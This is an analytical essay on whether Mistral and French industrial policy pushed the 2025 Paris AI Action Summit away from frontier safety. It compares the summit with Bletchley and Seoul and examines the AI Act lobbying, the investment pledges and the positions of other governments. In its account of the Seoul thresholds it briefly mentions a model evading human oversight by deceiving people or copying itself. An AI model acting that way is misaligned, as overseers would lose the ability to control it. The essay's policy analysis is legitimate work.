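# Did French industrial interests such as Mistral drive the Paris AI Action Summit away from safety?

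## What changed between Bletchley Park and Paris

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of international AI summits that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and continued with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. The Bletchley summit dealt mainly with safety, which here means preventing severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Such harm includes help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Paris summit focused mostly on innovation, investment and public benefit, and people who followed the series have argued about why ever since.

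One explanation is the influence of French industry, above all Mistral AI. Mistral is a Paris company that develops general-purpose models, and its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI analyst Peter Wildeford describes it as France's "national champion", a domestic company that a government favours to help it compete with foreign leaders.

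### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British hosts capped the Bletchley meeting at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The governments' joint statement, published by the UK Government as the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), opens with the benefits of AI and then turns to the most advanced AI models. The governments, including France, wrote that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They warned of deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning models that act against what people want from them. They also saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

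The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement, lists several practical results that came with the text. These include a plan for testing frontier models before and after release, a British AI Safety Institute to do some of that testing, and a scientific report on frontier risks led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published safety policies around the same time. Even Bletchley covered more than catastrophic risks. The statement records that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and it announces money for AI in medicine, schools and poorer countries. At Bletchley, France also became the host of the next full summit.

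The AI Seoul Summit widened the agenda beyond safety. In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, gave the goals of AI governance as "safety, innovation and inclusion". Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' text, according to the Australian Department of Industry's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

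On safety, though, Seoul went further than Bletchley. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out shared thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its maker took precautions. Their examples were a model that gives real help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon, and a model that can evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They wanted proposals ready for discussion before the French summit and expected the next edition of Bengio's report by then. Sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the same date. France signed the ministers' statement, so its government knew what was due by the summit.

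### The Paris programme

France made the event about ten times larger. According to CSIS, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. The summit itself came at the end of a longer "AI Action Week". The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists a scientific conference on 6 and 7 February, a cultural weekend, a forum of governments, companies, researchers and civil society on the 10th, and the leaders' session on the 11th.

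Five working groups had prepared the content since the summer of 2024, with more than 700 participants between them. The Élysée's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, from the French president's office, describes their subjects:

- Public-interest AI: a new platform to fund and share open data, models and tools.
- The future of work: a network of observatories to track what AI does to jobs.
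- Innovation and culture: faster adoption of AI, computing infrastructure, and payment for creative work.
- Trusted AI: security, manipulation of information, discrimination, and safety.
- Global governance: bringing together overlapping international initiatives, most of which leave out most countries.

Safety was therefore one topic inside one of the five themes. President Emmanuel Macron's foreword to the press kit still puts trusted AI, "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits", first among the summit's priorities, and the kit's section on trust calls safety and security central to it. That section covers cybersecurity and serious risks from malicious use, and says the summit will "take stock" of the companies' voluntary commitments. The schedule also included a half-day exercise on cyber crises involving AI systems, for 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts. But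 the trust section does not mention loss of human control, which the governments had named at both earlier summits. The three overall aims the kit sets out for the summit are wider access to AI, lower energy use and inclusive governance.

The Paris summit included a business day on 11 February, when companies and investors gathered at Station F, a start-up campus across the city from the leaders' meeting. *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025), from the French start-up news site Maddyness, describes plans for over 6,000 attendees, booths where start-ups would pitch to investors, and a presidential tour in the afternoon. *Business Day* (2025), from the start-up association France Digitale, lists organisers from both industry and the state, namely the association itself, the trade body Numeum, the public investment bank Bpifrance, the economy ministry's directorate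 for enterprises and the government's French Tech mission. Roxanne Varza, who ran Station F, was also the summit's envoy for innovation and culture. This overlap was public and fairly ordinary for a trade event, but there was no comparable day for safety, and Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

### How the organisers handled the International AI Safety Report

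Bengio's report was the most substantial result of the Bletchley summit. About 100 experts, nominated by 30 countries including France, worked on it. The UK Government published it in January 2025, explicitly in anticipation of the Paris summit. In *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, Bello (2025) still expected the report to be presented in Paris.

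Bengio presented the report's findings away from the Grand Palais, at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, on Thursday 6 February, according to The Sun Malaysia's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. Accounts of the summit itself come mainly from people who attended or followed it closely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers confined discussion of the report to "a back room" and that the opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet recalled banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and thought the hosts had sidelined the scientists who wrote the report. According to Wildeford, the report was relegated to one of many side events and then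 ignored.

All four of these writers work on AI risk and wanted the report to feature prominently, so their adjectives may be too strong. Their claim that the report was off the main stage is more reliable, because their accounts agree on it and less partisan observers noticed the same thing. CSIS found Bengio "omnipresent at the side events". AI for Good's *AI Action Summit Report*, on the website of a United Nations programme that promotes AI, called the Safety Report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". That last phrase fits the official plan quite well. The press kit's section on trust, which doesn't name the report, credits Bletchley with starting a scientific consensus and then says the time has come for technical solutions and common standards.

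Safety researchers did meet that week. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose work includes AI policy, listed an invitation-only event on 9 February about AI safety institutes and safety at frontier laboratories. But a head of government who attended only the official sessions could easily have missed the subject.

### What the declaration says

The leaders' session ended with the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, or the Paris declaration. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Published counts of the signatories differ. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs. The organisers' first list, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries because it includes some organisations and lists Estonia twice. One of the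 organisations is Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, but Mistral is not on the list. The later official version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), drops the organisations and adds Cambodia. It lists 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.

The English text of the summit statement on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada sets six priorities: making AI more accessible, keeping it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration, steering its effect on work, making it sustainable, and coordinating governance. It then lists three projects, none of which is about severe risk: the platform for public-interest AI, with nine founding countries; an observatory on AI's energy use with the International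 Energy Agency; and the network of observatories on jobs.

The Paris statement covers safety in a short paragraph near the end. The signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and then "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic drafting, "note" is about the weakest form of acknowledgment. The signatories promise further work on only one risk, the risk to "information integrity" (roughly, disinformation), and on transparency.

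The Paris declaration leaves out much of what was in the Bletchley text. It does not use the word "frontier" or mention catastrophic harm, biotechnology, cyberattacks or loss of control. It also omits the special responsibility of the companies that build the most powerful systems and the promise to develop tools for testing those systems. It mentions neither the thresholds that ministers had agreed to work on in Seoul nor Bengio's report. Instead of the "future international AI Safety Summits" that Bletchley's signatories had anticipated, the Paris text lists a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on ethics and two large AI conferences as upcoming events.

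The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that the member states had approved the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Whatever pressure produced its thin paragraph on safety therefore came mostly before the speeches in Paris.

### The Seoul commitments and Mistral

What happened to the companies' promises is the clearest test of whether Paris continued the earlier summits. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Zhipu.ai from China, and Mistral from France. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK Government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024).

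AGORA's archive of AI policy documents has the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the commitments, a company first assesses the risks of a frontier model before release and, where appropriate, during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and checks how close its models have come. It then says which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or protection against theft of the model. It must say in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway, and in the extreme case it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining commitments cover internal responsibility, publication, and the role of outsiders in checking the work. Companies were to show all this in a published safety framework "by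 the upcoming AI Summit in France". The commitments were voluntary, and the text provides no penalty for breaking them.

Much of the industry produced the frameworks it had promised. Wildeford welcomed new ones from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and thought that every leading company then investing billions in AI had some voluntary commitment in place. CSIS also found that many signatories had complied, but saw none of them present a framework at the summit, where they showed new products instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that participating organisations held the presentations in hotels around Paris, at short notice. Campos and Touzet say that the official programme included no follow-up on the frameworks. If so, the organisers dropped the stock-taking that their own press kit had announced. No known document explains why, and a crowded agenda is about as good an explanation as a wish to spare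 someone embarrassment.

Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, which made the Paris summit the deadline for publishing a safety framework, but in mid-February 2025 Wildeford could find no framework from the company. Missing the deadline should have been especially embarrassing for Mistral because the summit was in its home city, yet hardly anyone seemed to care, which bothered Wildeford more than the lapse itself. CSIS says only that "many" signatories met the deadline, so missing it does not by itself set Mistral apart from every other signatory.

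In July 2025 Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's 2024 AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires signatories whose models pose systemic risks to write a framework much like the one companies promised in Seoul. Signing the code is some evidence that Mistral did not reject such rules outright, though it does not make up for the missed deadline.

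### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who blame French industry for the change often combine several claims, one of which is that Mistral shaped the agenda. Proving that would require evidence that the company, or people acting for it, asked for a change and that the organisers made it. The press kit presents Mistral as an example of French success, alongside Hugging Face and several smaller firms. Mistral's missing framework gave it a reason to dislike a public stock-taking, but that does not show that it prevented one.

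The French state could have pursued industrial goals through the summit without any company lobbying it. The government's own statements are already fairly strong evidence that it pursued such goals. An Élysée text of 7 February, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2025), ties the summit to "sovereignty and strategic independence" and expresses the hope that Europe will raise "tomorrow's international artificial intelligence champions". Sovereignty here means not depending on American or Chinese technology. Yet in the press kit the government is just as proud of the laboratories that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had opened in France, so the industrial policy it presented was much broader than support for one start-up.

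Another claim is that safety would have lost ground under any host. Because this can't be observed, the evidence has to be indirect and come from how other governments behaved before and after February 2025. The claim is compatible with the one about French industrial policy, because a host can pursue its own interests while other governments move the same way. The Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted nine months before Paris, partly supports the claim and partly weakens it. Governments there had already put innovation and inclusion beside safety, but they also agreed to work on risk thresholds, which the Paris declaration does not mention.

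## The case that Mistral and French investment goals set the agenda

Shortly before the summit, Andrea Miotti, head of Control AI, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, said France seemed to be trying to turn a meeting about safety into "a French industry fair". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the downgrading of safety looked like a message to companies that France would not put obligations on them. Neither mentioned Mistral in these remarks, but people who suspect the company can point to events going back to 2023, when it lobbied against EU rules for the kind of model it builds and the French government took its side. Two people from Mistral then sat on the commission that sketched a programme for the summit, and the commission's co-chair went on to organise the summit. At the summit, Macron promoted French companies and announced €109 billion of investment.

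### Mistral and the AI Act

The first draft of the AI Act mostly regulated uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament proposed duties for the companies that make general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use the models. The duties included checking how a model could affect people's fundamental rights.

Mistral was about two months old. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, describes remarkable access for a company with 22 employees. Mistral's representatives soon met the head of the European Commission's digital department, and Macron invited the company to dinner at the Élysée. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. His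 post suggests that Macron's staff were listening, but he does not say what the announcement was, so the post isn't evidence about the AI Act in particular.

Mistral argued that the EU should regulate how people use AI, not the models themselves. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, argued the same in Berlin. By the autumn, France, Germany and Italy were jointly resisting the Parliament's proposals. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Pouget judged that France "almost sank" the whole law.

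Negotiators settled the text of the EU AI Act in December 2023 after a 36-hour meeting. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they dropped most of the binding duties that the Parliament wanted, but kept transparency rules for general-purpose models and stricter duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. By the group's count, only OpenAI's GPT-4 met that threshold at the time. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told Le Monde that the final law was "perfectly manageable for us".

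Mistral and its allies clearly got much of what they wanted. Their lobbying removed broader protections from the law. The law kept stricter duties, such as testing a model and reducing severe risks, but set them at a level that exempted Mistral for the time being. These duties are the part of the law closest to what governments discussed at Bletchley Park.

### Cédric O and the Microsoft deal

Mistral's main lobbyist in 2023 was Cédric O, who had advised Macron on the digital economy and then served as France's digital minister until May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the lower house's record of a hearing with him. When O left government, the French ethics authority for public officials had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues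 and from owning shares in technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that his Mistral shares earned him €23 million, but does not explain how he could hold them despite the ban.

O testified under oath on 13 May 2026, before a parliamentary inquiry into France's dependence on foreign technology. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that his position on the AI Act had changed as he moved from the government to Mistral. O answered that his views had not changed "one iota". Corporate Europe Observatory had already contrasted his lobbying with his remark as minister in 2022 that "we need more regulation".

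The contrast is weaker than it looks. O told the inquiry that he favoured strict rules for risky uses and for companies with very many users. He even regretted the EU's delay to its rules for high-risk uses, which would burden his new company, a maker of AI products for children's education. He opposed regulating a model because of the computing power behind it. That idea entered the debate after he had left office, so he may well have been truthful about his opinions. But his financial interest had changed, since he now owned part of a company that the new rules could cover.

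Some details in his testimony were inaccurate. He dated the rules he objected to to September 2023, three months after the Parliament's proposal, and said that companies above the threshold must ask for authorisation, whereas the Act requires them to notify the European Commission.

In February 2024, two months after the AI Act negotiations ended, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. The deal was awkward for Mistral, which had asked for light rules so that Europe could have its own AI. Green members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The suspicion rests largely on the timing and on reports that the big American companies had lobbied less towards the end of the talks. The investment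 was also small compared with the several hundred million euros that O testified Mistral had already raised before the Act.

The AI Act fight matters for the summit because Mistral argued against regulating models, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts are largely about what frontier models can do, regardless of who uses them. A government that accepted Mistral's argument would have had little reason to build on either text, although France had signed both and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments.

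### From the French AI Commission to the summit

The French government created its AI Commission in September 2023, in the middle of the AI Act negotiations. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's final report, *AI* (2024), lists both Mensch and O as members. O was advising Mistral for almost the whole period of the commission's work. The fifteen members also included the two co-chairs, Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, along with a trade unionist, several academics, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. All served in a personal capacity. The report expresses a majority view, so Mensch and O could influence the text but not dictate it.

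The members gave little weight to warnings about extinction, writing that such prospects were "still hypothetical" and "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". They cited a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and wrote that generative AI did not seem to make biological or chemical weapons easier to produce than an online search did. But they wanted France to be able to test the most advanced systems so that it could spot new risks early. Their chart of risks includes "critical emergent behavior", cyberterrorism and biosecurity.

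The clearest link between Mistral and the summit's programme is in the commission's chapter on international governance. It proposed using the French summit to build global governance of AI and to make progress in four other areas: AI for the common good, innovation and openness, the future of work, and safe and secure systems. The summit adopted nearly the same five themes. Macron's office asked Bouverot, who had overseen the proposal, to lead the summit preparations while she was still finishing the commission's report.

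The same chapter also counts against the theory. The commission wanted the summit to found a World AI Organization with power to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The organization would also have assessed the science regularly, much as the UN's climate panel does. Mensch and O, like the other members, gave the report their general approval, which would be odd if they were there to protect Mistral from regulation. The summit created no such organization, but a treaty body with binding powers would have been very hard to agree on within a year, even without opposition from companies.

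### How Bouverot and Macron promoted French companies

Five days before the summit opened, Bouverot, its chief organiser, told the foreign affairs committee of the French lower house that the summit had "a clear economic objective", to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), she also called it an opportunity "to promote French solutions and players". She was answering a deputy who feared that France would become a mere consumer of foreign technology, and in the same sentence she talked about working with allies who share French values. She named Mistral and Kyutai, a French AI laboratory, as examples of the open-source approach she wanted France to back. However, the company representative on the panel with her was from Google.

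In a television interview on the eve of the summit, Macron told viewers to download Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, rather than ChatGPT. His speech at the end of the first day, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), reads much like a pitch to investors. He announced that Peugeot and Citroën, both Stellantis brands, had reached an agreement with Mistral that day. He urged European companies "to buy European", saying that American, Chinese and Indian companies already favour good products from home. He asked his audience to choose Europe and France for AI, and said this was "exactly what this summit is about".

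He was addressing entrepreneurs and investors, and he left regulation and the public interest for the leaders' session the next day. He mentioned copyright and the protection of children, but not severe risks from AI.

All this adds to the evidence of industrial policy, but it is much weaker evidence of Mistral's power, because a president who wants his country to have a large AI company has good reason to promote the best candidate without being asked.

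France also had a budgetary reason to court investors. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, puts planned state spending under the national AI strategy at €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025, a third less than the government had first announced. At the summit, Macron launched the strategy's next phase and announced investment pledges worth roughly a hundred times the 2023 to 2025 budget.

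### Who pledged the €109 billion

Macron described the €109 billion as private investment, both foreign and French. The largest pledge came from the United Arab Emirates, for a single data-centre campus. The French presidency estimated that investment at €30 billion to €50 billion, according to *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025), an AFP report in Fortune. The other figures below come from a Reuters list, reprinted by iTiger as *FACTBOX-Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit*, and from the technology news site Verdict.

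| Investor | Country | Amount | Purpose | Status in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | Data-centre campus of up to 1 gigawatt | Part of an agreement signed on 6 February |
| Brookfield | Canada | €20 billion | AI projects, including data centres | Announced for the summit |
| Digital Realty | United States | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille | Possible total, not a fixed sum |
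| Apollo | United States | $5 billion | Energy projects linked to AI | Initial funding |
| Amazon | United States | Over €1.2 billion | Cloud infrastructure | Already pledged in May 2024 |
| Equinix | United States | €630 million | Data centres around Paris and in Bordeaux | Part of a €750 million commitment |

The Emirati and Brookfield pledges come to €50 billion to €70 billion, or 46 to 64 per cent of the total. Adding the four American companies raises the foreign share to roughly 57 to 76 per cent, without counting other foreign investors. Almost all of this money was for data centres and the electricity to run them.

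The total also combined very different kinds of promises. Amazon's pledge was nine months old. FluidStack, an AI cloud company, had signed only a memorandum of understanding, which usually doesn't commit anyone to spending money. The Emirati pledge was a range, and the difference between its high and low ends was as large as Brookfield's entire pledge.

Investors had revised several of the plans by 2026, mostly upwards. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*, from 1 June 2026, reports that Brookfield planned to raise its investment to €30 billion, for sites near Cambrai and at Escaudain in northern France. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and the state bank Bpifrance expected to choose a second site soon, worth about €7.5 billion. The largest plan on the list was a new one from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, to build 5 gigawatts of data centres, starting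 with €45 billion for 3.1 gigawatts by 2031. The rising pledges show that investors were still interested, but the list covers investments still to come and names no finished campus from the 2025 pledges.

### Did the money serve Mistral?

Mistral could gain from the building boom, since training and running models takes enormous computing capacity. It also gained a direct stake in May 2025, when it joined MGX, Bpifrance and the chipmaker Nvidia in a venture to build a large AI campus near Paris. But that was three months after the summit, and it doesn't show that Mistral helped plan the event.

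Other parts of the investment drive are hard to reconcile with what Mistral's leaders say they want. Mensch testified to the same inquiry a day before O. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records him arguing that European companies should be the ones to turn France's spare electricity into AI services. Electricity is only about 10 per cent of the cost of such a service, he said, so if Europe supplies just the energy, 90 per cent of the value goes elsewhere. He put the French surplus at nearly 9 gigawatts on average and expected the companies with the most capital to take much of it. At full power, SoftBank's project alone would use more than half of that surplus.

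O was similarly uneasy about foreign ownership. When Chatelain reminded him that he had worried about EU subsidies for data centres that Europeans don't own, O replied that Europe should divide its scarce grid connections between American data centres and European companies. Organisers writing an agenda for Mistral would probably have tried to reserve more of the land, power and public contracts for European firms. Macron instead invited investors from everywhere, which suits a government that wants jobs, tax revenue and computing capacity in France and cares less about who owns that capacity.

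### French policy before Mistral

France's preferences also predate Mistral, which Mensch and his partners founded in April 2023. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, as Pouget points out, and French governments had treated open-source software as a route to sovereignty for at least a decade. The national AI strategy also dates from 2018. Mistral may have persuaded the government so easily in the AI Act talks because ministers already believed its argument and the company made that belief look realistic.

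Mistral probably still made a difference. Before 2023 France could favour openness in principle, but it had no prominent maker of large models to defend. The Cour des comptes counted one French company working on generative models at the start of that year and about ten soon afterwards. Once France had a national champion, strict rules for models would visibly hurt a French company. Pouget warned in July 2024 that France would have to convince other countries that it was not "simply" protecting its own would-be champions. Macron's promotion of Mistral's Le Chat seven months later probably made that harder.

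The timing weakens the case that O was the link. He stopped advising Mistral in February 2024, before the summit's working groups began that summer. Private pressure is still possible, since he may have kept his shares and contacts, and Mensch still ran the company. But no known letter, email, meeting note or testimony shows Mistral asking the organisers to give safety less room. When O testified under oath, Chatelain brought up the summit only to ask about data centres, and nobody asked O whether Mistral had tried to influence the summit's agenda.

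## The case that governments were turning away from safety anyway

Mistral's influence matters less if other governments were losing interest in safety at the same time. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Rob Reich, a Stanford scholar who spoke at an event during the summit week, said there had been a major shift in focus from AI risk to opportunity and national self-interest, and he gave three causes. France wanted to prove that Europe could do more than regulate Californian companies. The open-source movement, which wants developers to release models for others to use and modify, had turned the debate against closed systems. Then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched the performance of frontier models at a fraction of the cost, and governments began to think harder about competition.

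Reich's account only partly conflicts with the explanation based on French interests, since he lists French ambition as a cause and France had promoted open source for years. DeepSeek is the only cause he lists in which France had no part. The stronger claim, that safety would have become less of a priority under any host, depends on what other governments did and when.

### The United States

Vice President JD Vance addressed the leaders on 11 February, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. He told them he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he expected AI to make workers more productive without replacing them, so he thought holding it back would sacrifice large benefits. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that it would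 favour the companies that already led the market. He said those same companies were very often the ones demanding safety rules, and that governments should ask whom the rules would really benefit.

Much of the speech was about Europe. Vance criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers data protection. He said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also said the future of AI would depend on power plants and chip factories, not on "hand-wringing about safety".

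According to *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, posted by lmmx (2025), Vance did say near the end that safety concerns need not all disappear, but that governments should focus on the opportunity. He also promised to protect American AI from theft and to keep dangerous capabilities away from hostile states. He took the danger from adversaries seriously but said nothing about models that escape human control.

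According to Pouget, the French AI Commission suggested in March 2024 that talk of severe risks was helping to justify barriers that would leave AI to the dominant companies, most of them American. Vance made a similar argument against incumbents on behalf of American start-ups. Neither government needed to persuade the other, which gives some support to the idea of a wider trend away from safety.

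The American refusal to sign is weaker evidence than the speech. Washington gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS reports that the administration disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity and the environment. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'* mentions similar reports about words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". None of these objections concerns severe risk, and the declaration contained so little about it that there was hardly anything to object to. The organisers may have kept the safety paragraph short to win an American signature, though no known document shows that this was their motive.

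### The United Kingdom

Britain gave almost the opposite reason for refusing. A government spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough on the "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to another member of the House of Lords five months later.

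The AI minister, Feryal Clark, gave Parliament a little more detail in March. In her written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she said Britain had "worked hard" for wording that balanced opportunity with security but could not reach agreement on every part. She did not say which passages were in dispute or who had resisted the British proposals. If her account is right, at least one government asked for more on security during the drafting and did not get enough of it, which is evidence against the view that no government still wanted the subject in the text.

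Many people doubted the official explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement the government would disagree with. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), reporters at the regulatory news service MLex, noted speculation that Britain mainly wanted to side with Washington. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green saw both a strategic alignment with the United States and an older British preference for lighter rules than the EU's. Downing Street denied that the decision was about the United States.

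Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, also doubt that Britain was following Trump. They trace the refusal to the Labour government's search for economic growth. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 had already treated light regulation as an advantage over other countries, and the government had put off its promised AI bill. If Critch and Luke are right, Britain was moving away from regulation for domestic reasons, and its complaint about security was at most part of the reason it refused.

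Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Reich and CSIS both cite the new name as a sign of safety's decline, but the institute's remit is evidence against that reading. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its work "won't change".

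In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee on 24 February, Kyle (2025) also cited Bengio's International AI Safety Report. He wrote that governments had to consider possible risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The letter took up loss of human control and cited a report that discusses it, though the declaration issued less than two weeks earlier had mentioned neither. The institute kept safety in the narrow sense of preventing severe harm and gave up some of the wider topics. The new name may also have been meant to please Washington, where Vance had just complained about ideological bias in AI, but the delayed bill is much better evidence of a British retreat than the name is.

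### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke straight after Vance, who had already left. Her speech, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), was friendlier to safety than his but took a similar direction. She said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that Europe now had to act. She defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people, then promised to "cut red tape". Bortoletto (2025) wrote in *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence* that Brussels appeared to be aligning with Washington. According to the German broadcaster DW, Macron also favoured less red tape in his closing address but said that regulation was still necessary.

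Von der Leyen also launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission proposed to add €50 billion. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, for training very large models. The Commission's first contribution would come from existing EU programmes, so not all of the public money was new. Still, the EU, like France, was using the summit to announce large investments in AI.

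On the day of the speech, the Commission also listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI to sue for compensation. It would have set rules on disclosing evidence and, in some cases, required courts to presume a point in the claimant's favour unless the defendant disproved it. The withdrawal looked sudden. Only three weeks before, Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, had set out a timetable for adopting it, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). A six-week consultation had opened on 3 February.

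Tasioulas and colleagues cite the withdrawal alongside a "Trump factor", their term for pressure nudging the EU towards the American approach. Vance's speech can hardly have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission adopted the work programme containing it on the same day. The Trump administration's known views may have had some effect, but the Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) also says the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit.

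Europe also had older reasons for lighter rules. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on EU competitiveness. He named the AI Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models as an example of a cautious approach that "hinders innovation", according to Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*. Von der Leyen promised at the time to act on his report.

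The EU went further in 2026. An amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and education, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). On 2 August 2026, the Commission nevertheless gained its powers to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported that month. The EU's retreat therefore affected liability and high-risk uses more than the severe risks discussed at Bletchley Park.

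### China

China gave up very little by signing the declaration, which sets no binding limits on any country's models and only notes the companies' earlier promises. By signing, China could present itself as a supporter of international cooperation on a day when the United States refused to sign. It could also endorse wider access to AI while Vance was warning the same audience against technology from authoritarian states. This is an inference from the text and the occasion, since the Chinese government's private reasons aren't known.

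China also complicates the claim that governments were abandoning safety. It too had signed the Bletchley declaration, and around the time of the Paris summit it announced a new body that CSIS describes as its answer to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute.

France and China published a joint declaration on AI governance in early May 2024, about two weeks before the Seoul summit. Pouget cites it as an example of France's appeal to governments that found Washington and Brussels less reliable and more judgmental. France was therefore looking for partners outside the British and American approach well before the Trump administration took office.

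### What the dates rule out

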